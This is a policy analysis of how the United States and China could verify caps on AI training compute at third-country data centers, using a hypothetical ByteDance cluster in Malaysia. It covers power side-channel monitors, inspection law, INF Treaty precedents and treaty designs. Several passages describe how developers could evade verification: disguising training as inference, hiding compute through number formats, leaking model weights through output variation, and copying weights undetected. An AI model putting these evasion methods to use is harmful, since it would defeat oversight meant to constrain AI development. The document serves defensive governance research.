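Most of the recent experiments use power readings, because an outsider can take them without relying on the tenant's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while it ran 17 openly available AI models and 25 other kinds of work. From five seconds of readings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. The software detected three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. It detected the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time, or at least 98 percent with an additional test.

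A verifier could also record what the declared work looks like and investigate anything different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on an H200 that alternated between declared inference and hidden training. The monitor caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, the test used only one chip running a very small model, and the chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours. If the same rate held for each of 36,000 chips, the verifier would get about 4,000 false alarms an hour, so it would need a way to combine readings before sending anyone to investigate.

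The monitor's weak point is the original recording of the chip's permitted work. In Kimpson's tests, if the chip also did some training during that recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training. A recording from one session also matched measurements from other days poorly. At a site abroad, the verifier would therefore need staff in the building for several sessions, with enough control over the machines to be sure the tenant wasn't running anything else.

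One meter for the whole data center would be far easier to install than a sensor on every chip. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes the data center's power draw rise and fall at the same rate. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96 percent of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise they tried defeated most five-minute checks, but a full day of readings exposed at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computing to produce an equally good model. However, the power data were simulated, and other loads with a regular cycle can cause false alarms.

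Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. The energy needed for one operation depends on the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which a tenant can change. A verifier has to allow for this variation, which leaves room for hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements of the effect on Nvidia A100 chips and describes a way to hide computing equal to at least 41 percent of a machine's full rated capacity. In the worst case, a meter couldn't rule out hidden computing equal to 116 percent of that capacity, because hidden work can use a faster number format than declared work.

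With the strictest restrictions and the ability to repeat the declared work, the verifier could reduce the worst case to 5.9 percent. At full rated capacity, the Malaysian cluster would perform 6.3 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days. If the A100 result applied to its B200s, 5.9 percent of that would be about 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold in the EU AI Act.

### Keeping secrets from one another

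Most designs for workload verification have two parties: a prover, who runs the cluster and has secrets to protect, and a verifier. In a third country, at least four parties have secrets:

- The tenant wants to protect its model, code and data.
- The operator wants to protect its other customers, its prices and the layout of its network.
- The host state may have government work running in the same building.
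- The chip maker wants to protect its designs and the software built into its chips.

ByteDance and Aolani would have to share the prover's role. ByteDance would have to provide the code and data, because Aolani couldn't explain the code, but only Aolani could let technicians in to clamp sensors onto the cables. Giving ByteDance its own rows of machines, with a separate network link and power feed, would keep other customers' work out of the records. This is practical for a tenant that fills a hall, but much less so for one that rents a changing share of a shared cluster.

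ByteDance would probably suspect that an American sensor next to its machines was there to steal its model. To reassure it, Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, openly published designs, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. They also suggest limiting how much data each device can send out. Using the same designs everywhere should also discourage sabotage, because a government that hid a weakness in one would expose its own developers' clusters.

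Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway that doesn't require the prover and verifier to trust the same processor. A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the data entering and leaving the data center, then sends the hashes to the verifier over an optical fiber. A splitter on the fiber gives the prover a copy of the light signal, so the prover can confirm that only hashes are leaving. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers, but they haven't built one.

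The gateway also has to be the only data connection out of the building, so someone must guard against others. The tenant has to keep all the hashed data for as long as the agreement requires, which may be long after its lease has ended and the operator has rented the machines to someone else.

Some information could still leave through the gateway. A dishonest developer could hide data in the slight variations that occur in a model's answers for technical reasons. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. At the same rate per chip, the Malaysian cluster would need about 13 days. Making the answers exactly reproducible would remove most of the variation, and the researchers note that DeepSeek has already published software for this.

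### Building, installing and guarding the equipment

Each side could build the components it most needs to trust. Aolani's technicians could then install the equipment while American and Chinese representatives watched. The Malaysian cluster would need about 500 sensors with one per rack, compared with 36,000 with one per chip, but the per-rack readings would be less precise.

Guards at the entrance would still work for the operator or the host state, so neither rival could rely on them completely. Seals and cameras would therefore have to reveal tampering by anyone, including the guards. Nuclear inspections are a good precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency collects data from over 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors worldwide, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary.

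The facility that repeats the calculations needs stronger protection, because it handles parts of the actual model. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier supply, secure and operate the chips, while the tenant's side controls the surrounding space and checks everything that leaves, including the staff. Harack and colleagues consider putting such a facility in a neutral location. One in Singapore, for example, could serve clusters across Southeast Asia without requiring Chinese tenants to send their models to the United States.

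US export controls could hinder verification. A facility with 500 B200s would have a rating of 18 million TPP, above the 12 million threshold in the US rule of November 2026. If BIS decided that repeating ByteDance's work counts as access, the facility would itself need a license.

China would have a harder time checking American developers. To verify OpenAI's work in Abu Dhabi, it would want chips it trusted, but the United States doesn't allow Blackwell chips into China. OpenAI could convert its code to run on Chinese chips, an approach Baker and colleagues consider possible, but that would take a lot of work and the results might match less closely. One expert they interviewed said that imitating Nvidia's chips in software would take roughly 10,000 times as much computing, so it would be practical only for tiny samples. The United States might have to supply the chips and let China examine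 and guard them.

### Models and data that cross borders

A model trained in Malaysia may be stored in China and answer users from Japan. Each site could keep accurate records without anyone noticing that they concern the same model. Hashes could connect them. If every declared job included a hash of the model it started from and a hash of the model it produced, a verifier could follow the model from one lease to the next. In this example, each training job stays below 10²⁶ FLOP:

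| Job | Place | Starts from | Produces | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | Malaysia | Nothing | Model A | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Further training | Japan | Model A | Model B | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Compression | China | Model B | Model C | Negligible |
| Answering users | Japan | Model C | Text | Not training |

Model C took 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which would violate a cap of 10²⁶. Neither Malaysia's records nor Japan's on their own would show this. To detect it, someone would have to keep a common register of models, which Harack and colleagues list among the possible mechanisms.

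The compression job has to be in the register even though it takes almost no computing. Developers often compress a model before release so that it takes less computing to run, and the compressed file has an entirely different hash. If the developer didn't declare the compression, Model C would look like a new model with no history. A verifier who finds an unknown hash at the Japanese site should therefore ask where the model came from. The developer might say it downloaded an openly published model, which is easy to check. It might instead say it trained the model in China before the agreement began, which is hard to verify, so the agreement would need a starting inventory of existing models or a rule for estimating how much computing went into a model with no records.

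Verifiers also need to know where training data came from. A developer can use a large model in one country to generate millions of examples, then train another model on them elsewhere. Negotiators would have to decide whether the computing used to generate the examples counts toward the second model, but a verifier can apply their rule only if the data file's hash can be traced to the job that produced it.

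Data laws may determine where a sample can be recomputed. A developer might do a model's general training in Malaysia and then customize it in China on a client's private data, which can't leave the country. The facility in Singapore could recompute segments of the Malaysian training, but checking the customization would require a second trusted facility in China. That facility would need either chips that the United States was willing to send to China or Chinese chips that the United States was willing to trust.

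Hashes can establish where a declared model came from, but not how many copies exist. Anyone with access to the weights could copy them to an undeclared computer within hours, and the register wouldn't change. The copy would become visible only if someone ran it at a site where the verifier checked models, or ran it on enough undeclared computing to attract attention.

### What could start now

An operator such as Aolani could provide some evidence immediately: customer files, job logs, electricity meter readings and interviews with its technicians. This evidence would probably expose a careless violation, such as a month of training on a cluster that the tenant had declared idle.

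Readings from sensors inside a chip are much weaker evidence when the operator is careful. Gargiulo and Kulp note that software under the operator's control reads these sensors, so the operator could forge the readings or replay old ones. Abroad, the operator and the tenant are separate companies, so a false record might require both to lie. But an operator that depends on one large tenant for its rent has an obvious reason to help that tenant. The verifier could avoid this problem by using its own sensor, though Gargiulo and Kulp expect this to require physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

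How much the cheap measures can achieve depends on what the tenant has declared. If the tenant says that a cluster only answers users' requests, any large training run would be a violation, and a single power meter might be enough to detect it. Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the cluster. The group could still answer text requests but couldn't take part efficiently in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring, and the verifier wouldn't have to see any code.

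If the tenant has declared training, the verifier learns nothing new from a meter that detects training. It needs to know how large the run was and which model it produced. To find out, it would have to repeat part of the work in a trusted facility. ByteDance's use of the Malaysian cluster for research would probably be such a case. So the first workable arrangement might cover inference sites abroad and require large training runs to happen in the developer's home state until the stronger equipment was ready. Chinese developers would find that hard to accept, since they went abroad largely because they couldn't get the best training chips at home.

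The draft treaty is harsher on clusters that nobody can check adequately. Their owners must switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that they stay off. In Malaysia, much of the cost would fall on Aolani, which could be left with 36,000 expensive chips that it couldn't rent out, even if it had broken no rule. The risk of such a loss might persuade operators to accept monitoring equipment that their tenants would rather not have.

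## Whose consent an inspection needs, and how an agreement could bind host states

Sensors, seals and spot checks depend on someone letting the verifier into a data center. To inspect the cluster that Aolani plans to run for ByteDance, a verifier would need permission from the Malaysian government and, in practice, from Aolani. An agreement would have to secure that permission before a dispute arose, because a host state that decided case by case could refuse the visits that mattered most.

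### Legal claims on a foreign data center

International law gives governments several grounds for claiming jurisdiction over a data center. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on two. A state can regulate what happens on its territory, which covers the building. It can also regulate its own citizens and companies abroad, which covers an operator or tenant headquartered in that state. The United States also claims jurisdiction based on where chips come from. Its export rules still apply to American-designed chips after their sale, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a license when a Malaysian operator switches chips from one tenant to another.

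For the cluster in Malaysia, these claims give different governments different powers:

| Government | Basis of its claim | What it can do alone | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | The building is on its territory | Send in officials, demand Aolani's records | Make ByteDance's engineers in China explain their code |
| China | ByteDance is a Chinese company | Order ByteDance to declare the work or stop it | Enter the building or command Aolani |
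| Singapore or the Cayman Islands | Aolani's nationality, which is uncertain | Order Aolani to keep records | Enter the building |
| United States | Nvidia designed the chips | Refuse new chips, blacklist Aolani | Enter the building or seize the chips |

A government with a valid claim may still be unable to enforce it. According to Richardson and colleagues, enforcement depends on the government's power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. China could order ByteDance to hand over the job logs from Malaysia, but if Aolani held the logs, ByteDance could only ask for them, and Malaysia could forbid Aolani to release them. Both the United States and China have laws that require their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Even so, Richardson and colleagues expect that a government would have to negotiate with the host state before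 relying on such claims.

The American claim based on chip origin is strong before delivery and much weaker afterwards. The US government can stop a shipment at a server maker in California. Once the chips are running in Malaysia, it can threaten Aolani with penalties or a cutoff of future supplies, but someone else has to let inspectors in.

### Operators as record-keepers

An operator's records can be useful even if no inspector visits. Richardson and colleagues build on an earlier proposal that operators should keep records for governments, check what AI companies claim about their use of computing, and enforce rules on them. To estimate how far such a system could reach, they collected 775 data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of total investment value. Among projects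 with reported AI uses, the American share of value was 56 percent. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5 percent of total value, which is probably an underestimate because public information on Chinese data centers is scarce.

The researchers combined their result with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States:

54% + (46% × 48%) = 76%

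This is roughly the share of world capacity over which the US government could make a legal claim, either because the data center is on American soil or because its operator is American. The US government could inspect a much smaller share. The estimate is rough because it treats investment as a stand-in for computing, includes planned projects, and uses data that end in the third quarter of 2024. The operator is unknown for 36 percent of the investment value. The listed operators also include Equinix, which in many places only rents out space and may know little about what its customers compute.

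The approach would work best at a site such as Oracle's in Malaysia, where ByteDance is reportedly a tenant. The United States could require Oracle to record the tenant's ultimate parent, the number of chips and the hours of use, and China could require ByteDance to declare the same figures. Because the companies answer to rival governments, matching records would be fairly good evidence that they are accurate. However, both companies have a commercial interest in keeping the lease.

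Aolani is a harder case because neither the United States nor China can regulate it as a domestic company. Its situation isn't unusual. Richardson and colleagues identified neither an American nor a Chinese operator for 47 percent of the investment value in their data. At most of the sites in that 47 percent, only the host state or another third country could require an operator to keep records.

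### How Soviet inspectors entered American bases in Western Europe

The closest precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union on 8 December 1987. It required them to eliminate a class of ground-launched missiles, many of which were in allied countries. Soviet inspectors were due to count 429 American missiles at bases in Britain, West Germany, Belgium and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *For NATO Allies, Political Relief but Military Concerns*.

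The treaty gave each side the right to inspect sites in these "basing countries" as well as in the other's territory. Because two governments can't give each other the right to enter a third country, the United States signed a separate agreement with Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain three days after the treaty was signed. Belgium also exchanged notes with the Soviet Union in February 1988, and the two commitments formed the legal basis for Soviet inspections on Belgian soil (Belgian Chamber of Representatives, 1988). East Germany and Czechoslovakia likewise agreed to American inspections of Soviet bases. President Reagan sent these diplomatic papers to the Senate with the treaty (Federation of American Scientists, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*).

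The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1991) gives the procedure for the five Western hosts:

1. The Soviet Union proposed a list of inspectors, which the United States passed on. A host had 15 days to object, but only to people who had committed a crime in the host country or the United States, or whom either country had expelled. It had to issue visas within 25 days of receiving the list.
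2. When the Soviet Union announced an inspection, the United States had to tell the host immediately. For some kinds of inspection, the Soviet Union had to give at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival, under the inspection protocol reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.
3. The host had 90 minutes to approve the flight plan. The team landed at an agreed airport, where the host and the United States could examine its equipment and impound anything unrelated to the inspection.
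4. The host might learn which base the team would visit only an hour before the team left the airport. It had to get the inspectors there within nine hours of the Soviet Union's naming the site.
5. The inspection could last 24 hours, plus an extension of up to eight. Afterwards, the host could ask the United States for a briefing.

The inspectors had diplomatic immunity, and the United States paid for their meals and lodging. The treaty allowed up to 20 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

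The hosts had given up the power to block a visit, but they could still supply some of the escorts, choose the route from the airport and have an inspector who broke the rules disqualified. The United States also promised not to accept any change to the inspection rules that directly affected the hosts without their consent. The hosts took on only the duties they had expressly accepted, and the United States remained fully responsible to the Soviet Union for its facilities on their territory. The agreement entered into force with the treaty on 1 June 1988 and ran for 13 years, with no clause that let a host leave early.

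For the cluster in Malaysia, China would take the American role as the inspected party, the United States would take the Soviet role as inspector, and Malaysia would be the basing country. For Stargate UAE, the United States would again be the inspected party, and China would send the inspectors. The inspected party's responsibility for the site would be the hardest part to copy. American forces ran their own missile bases and could let inspectors in, but ByteDance is only a customer at Aolani's data center.

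The notice periods would be short enough for counting chips, because Aolani would have to remove almost one rack a minute to empty the planned 500-rack cluster in nine hours. They would be much too long for catching a forbidden job, because a tenant could stop the job and delete files within minutes. The cluster could also perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in those nine hours at 40 percent utilization. Short-notice visits could therefore confirm what hardware was there, but checking how it was used would require equipment that stayed in the building between visits.

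### What nuclear safeguards add, and where data centers differ

Nuclear safeguards show how to organize consent among many host states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, leaves some inspection rules to separate agreements. Each country negotiates its own with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors over 700 declared facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. In 144 countries, the agency's inspectors can also look for undeclared nuclear material. An AI agreement could state the general duty and leave host states such as Malaysia and the UAE to negotiate separate annexes.

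A government can accept inspections under a treaty it hasn't joined. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. MIRI's commentary suggests a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories. The Taiwan arrangement would also be a useful model for a host state willing to open a few data centers but not to join a US-Chinese agreement.

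Safeguards work only as long as the host is willing to keep them. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon despite the threat of sanctions. A data center is less valuable to its host than a nuclear deterrent, so a host such as Malaysia would have less reason to risk sanctions. But consent is more complicated for data centers than for missile bases or reactors in three ways.

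Private companies own and use most of the sites, so a promise by the Malaysian government might not entitle foreign inspectors to search Aolani's building unless Malaysian law or Aolani's contract allowed it. The United States passed a law in 1998 to make private companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Malaysia could pass a similar one for data centers.

Only one country's forces used an American missile base, whereas a Malaysian data center might have customers from ten countries, nine of which had not agreed to inspections. Malaysia's consent would have to specify which rooms, machines and records the inspectors could examine. Customers from those nine countries might leave if inspectors could examine the whole building, but inspectors limited to ByteDance's racks could miss a hidden job running on other racks.

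Developers can also move computing jobs between countries without moving any hardware. The INF Treaty defined a basing country by where missiles, launchers and their support structures stood at any time after 1 November 1987, according to the text at the Reagan Library (1987), so the list of hosts was short and fairly stable. By contrast, ByteDance could move a half-trained model from Malaysia to Norway overnight, and the verifier would then need Norway's consent to inspect. An agreement would have to forbid large jobs in any country that hadn't already consented to inspections.

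*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a treaty under which each state would report the AI chips on its territory and their unique identifiers. States would have to keep the most powerful chips in data centers, factories, storage or disposal sites, except during time-limited transit. Malaysia could do this without knowing anything about ByteDance's models. A verifier would get a good hardware count, but that count would not change if one of those models moved to Norway.

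### What host states want

Malaysia and Singapore stated some of their interests when they responded to the new US chip rule in November 2026. They mostly want to keep investors and chips. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with the US restrictions, which he said would give investors clear direction, according to Head Topics, an AI-assisted news aggregator.

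Singapore has offered something close to consent for inspections. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that his government could facilitate American checks on how companies in Singapore use advanced chips. It will not enforce other countries' export controls, but it promised to act against businesses that use Singapore to get around them. In a joint statement quoted in AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), two ministries said they were exploring "trusted access" to chips for Singaporean companies. On the same day, Singapore's digital minister and the head of BIS agreed to work on practical arrangements for such access.

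Singapore's position seems consistent, since its own officials would keep legal control and American officials would get the information they wanted without any power to give orders in Singapore. But the offer covers only the United States and concerns about American chips. A mutual agreement might require Singapore to admit Chinese inspectors to a data center where OpenAI was a tenant, and Wong didn't promise to do that.

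Malaysia's conditions look stricter. Johari said he had received no evidence that tenants had illegally re-exported chips, and that he wanted to see shipping manifests before acting. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. A government that insists on evidence before acting would find routine inspections easier to accept than a surprise visit based on foreign intelligence, because routine inspections don't imply wrongdoing. The United States might also be unable to show Malaysia its evidence without revealing a source.

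The November statements say little about privacy, but it matters to both countries' data center businesses, because customers could move elsewhere if inspectors saw their records.

The statements are also weak evidence of how host states would balance the two powers, because they respond to an American rule and these governments haven't faced a comparable Chinese demand. Malaysia has both Chinese tenants and American cloud companies to lose. The UAE has already promised Washington to cut its AI ties with China, so admitting Chinese inspectors to Stargate UAE would be awkward unless the United States asked it to. Most hosts would probably prefer joint US-Chinese inspections, which wouldn't require them to take a side.

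### Four designs for one cluster

Suppose the United States and China have capped training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, and ByteDance wants to use all 36,000 of Aolani's planned chips in Malaysia. Suppose also that BIS has licensed the lease. The two governments could deal with the cluster in four ways:

| Design | Access | Coverage | Main cost | Likely objectors | If Malaysia withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
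| Ban large computing in third countries | No routine visits, but still some checks for hidden tenants | US and Chinese developers | Lost leases and training capacity | Developers, operators, host states | The ban stays, but checks get harder |
| Allow it only in member states | Permanent monitoring and surprise inspections | Every large cluster in Malaysia | A national register and inspectors | Malaysia, operators, uninvolved tenants | Chips leave or shut down |
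| Declare it, with separate host consent | Agreed visits to declared sites | Declared US and Chinese use | Visits and monitoring equipment | Operators, other tenants, US officials who oppose the lease | ByteDance has to stop using the site |
| Supply chips only if the operator accepts inspection | A condition of new deliveries | Mostly new American chips | Compliance and perhaps lost chip sales | China, chip companies, host states | Deliveries stop, but installed chips still run |

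No government has proposed any of the four options as part of a US-Chinese agreement. MIRI's draft describes the membership option in the most detail, and American export policy already contains parts of the supply condition.

### A ban on large computing abroad

A ban on computing abroad looks simple because neither government needs the host country's permission to adopt it. China would order ByteDance to leave Malaysia, and the United States would order its developers to leave Abu Dhabi, Alberta and every other foreign location. The verifier could then concentrate on computing inside the two countries.

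The verifier would still need to confirm that the companies had left. ByteDance could return through an intermediary, and the verifier could learn who was behind the contract only from the operator's records or a visit. A ban would therefore reduce the number of inspections, but the verifier would still need host states' help with suspicious cases. Malaysia would have little reason to help after losing some of its best customers. A secretly rented cluster of this size could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 36 days.

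The burden would also be uneven. American developers could buy the same chips at home, though they might wait years for power. ByteDance couldn't take the B200s to China because US rules forbid it, so China would presumably demand access to better chips in return. Trump has threatened to stop American companies from building data centers abroad, which resembles the American half of this design, but nobody has offered China a corresponding deal.

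### Membership, as in MIRI's draft

MIRI wrote its draft in November 2025 to stop progress toward artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. That goal is much more drastic than a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the cluster could perform that much computation in under nine hours. Smaller runs above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. An agreement with a higher cap could still borrow the draft's clauses on host states.

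Under Articles V to VII, Malaysia would have to:

- declare every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s;
- submit a register with locations and, where available, serial numbers within 120 days, and update it at least every 90 days;
- give 14 days' notice before chips moved, and wait for approval;
- accept continuous on-site checks of how the chips were used.

The design's main strength is that these duties would apply no matter who owned or rented the chips, so ByteDance couldn't escape them by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary. But they would also be a heavy burden, because a single server with eight B200s would exceed the limit, which is about 47 times lower than the threshold in the US rule of November 2026. MIRI expects clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find, but thinks clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

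If other members suspected a hidden project, Article X would let them request a challenge inspection. Malaysia would have to admit the team within 24 hours, and officials from another member could inspect people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. The draft allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country, matching the INF Treaty's limit on short-notice visits.

The weak point is that a challenge inspection needs consensus in an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. China could therefore veto a challenge inspection of ByteDance's cluster, and the United States could veto one of OpenAI's in Abu Dhabi. By contrast, Soviet inspectors didn't need American approval for each visit. Permanent monitoring would make challenge inspections less important at declared sites, but it can't replace them at undeclared ones.

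Malaysia would have less say than Belgium had under the 1987 INF agreement, which gave host states a veto over changes that affected them. The Council could amend the agreement by consensus among its own members, so Washington and Beijing could add to Malaysia's duties without its consent. Malaysia could reject individual inspectors, because the inspected country must approve the team, but it would have no vote on the visit itself unless it joined the Council. These terms are hard to reconcile with Malaysia's insistence on evidence and its own law. Giving hosts the same veto as in the INF agreement would be an obvious improvement.

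MIRI's draft gives countries a strong reason to join, since Article VI presumes that members can buy AI chips and outsiders can't. A company in a country outside the agreement could still rent chips in Malaysia, but the cluster would be under the same monitoring. MIRI also says members could cut off such rentals if necessary.

To withdraw, Malaysia would have to give 12 months' notice. During that time, it would have to send its large clusters to a place the Council had approved or disable them permanently. Aolani could lose hardware worth more than $2.5 billion because of Malaysia's decision, and the draft doesn't say who would compensate it. Members could also take "protective actions" against a former member that pursued superintelligence, with military strikes as a last resort. These clauses might deter a host from joining as well as from leaving.

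MIRI mentions, but doesn't adopt, the option of using third countries to help enforce an agreement. The United States and China would put important AI infrastructure in a country that could confiscate or destroy it if either of them quit the agreement. Both powers would have to trust the host, and the host would have to be prepared to confront one of them. Malaysia has given no sign of wanting that role.

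### Declaration with separate host consent

Malaysia would have to do much less under an arrangement on the INF model. China and the United States would promise each other to declare their developers' large clusters abroad, and Malaysia would sign a short agreement with each of them to allow visits. It wouldn't have to accept the cap or search the country for small servers. These agreements could cover the same points as in 1987, including airports, notice, equipment checks, immunity, payment and lists of inspectors.

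Since ByteDance doesn't run the building, Aolani would also have to agree to inspections in the lease. China could get operators to agree by forbidding its developers to rent from any that refused. Aolani would then have a commercial reason to let inspectors in, even though China has no authority over it. Malaysia's consent would allow Aolani to do so without breaking local law, and other tenants would know from the lease clause, before they signed up, what inspectors could see.

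China would be responsible to the United States for the result, just as the United States was responsible to the Soviet Union for its bases in Belgium. If Aolani kept inspectors out, China would have to order ByteDance to stop using the cluster until they got in, rather than simply blaming Malaysia. This is probably the best way for a verifier to make use of China's legal claim on ByteDance.

The main drawback is that the agreement would cover only clusters that developers declared, and a company willing to cheat would leave one out. Malaysia could add a right to visit a small number of undeclared sites each year, with its own officials leading the team. It might accept that more easily than the 24-hour rule in MIRI's draft, especially if it could see the evidence before each visit. Without such a right, the verifier would depend on chip records, satellite images and whistleblowers for clues,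 then have to negotiate a visit while the tenant removed evidence.

The cost of inspecting one large site would be modest. A small team could check 300 chips in a 24-hour visit, or about one every five minutes. A permanent set of sensors would cost more, but the inspected party could pay for it, as the United States agreed to pay for Soviet inspectors' lodging.

A host state's withdrawal would also be less dramatic. The agreement could require ByteDance to stop its declared jobs and submit a final record before Malaysia's consent expired. Aolani would keep its chips and could rent them to customers outside the agreement, but ByteDance might secretly be one of those customers. A long notice period and a final count of the chips would help guard against this, but after that the verifier could again only monitor from outside.

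### Chips in return for inspection

The United States could instead make Aolani's next chip delivery depend on inspections. Malaysia would still have to let the inspectors in, but Aolani would ask it to, because the company expects to install 22,000 more chips in early 2027. Singapore's talks with BIS already link checks to chip access, although Singapore hasn't accepted a formal condition.

An inspection condition in US export licenses could start soonest, because BIS decides license applications case by case. It could also reach many countries, because the chips were American designs in every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues found chip information. But the condition would have the most force over new deliveries. Operators that already had enough chips could refuse inspection for years, and those that switched to Huawei would fall outside the condition unless China imposed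 the same one on its exports.

China's objection would be more fundamental. If BIS chose the sites, employed the inspectors and kept the results, China would learn no more than it does from other export controls, and American officials could use an inspection in Malaysia as a reason to end a Chinese developer's lease there. To make the condition mutual, the United States would have to require data centers with American tenants to admit Chinese or joint inspection teams before receiving more chips. American companies would object strongly, and Congress might too.

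If Malaysia withdrew its permission, the United States could stop deliveries, but the 36,000 installed chips would keep working. In another year at 40 percent utilization, they could perform about 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for ten training runs at the cap. MIRI's draft allows for switching chips off remotely when nobody can verify their use. Nvidia says its chips have no such switch, and a host state would probably not welcome one that foreign governments controlled.

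Conditional supply therefore seems more useful as a reward for host consent than as a replacement for it. Malaysia could sign the inspection agreement, and in return the United States could promise faster licenses for operators with access clauses in their leases. China would get declarations and visits at American sites abroad. Malaysia would get the predictable supply of chips and clear rules for investors that its ministers say they want. The United States would have to keep its promise for as long as the inspections continued, because a host that lost its chip supply after an unrelated trade dispute would have little reason to keep admitting inspectors.
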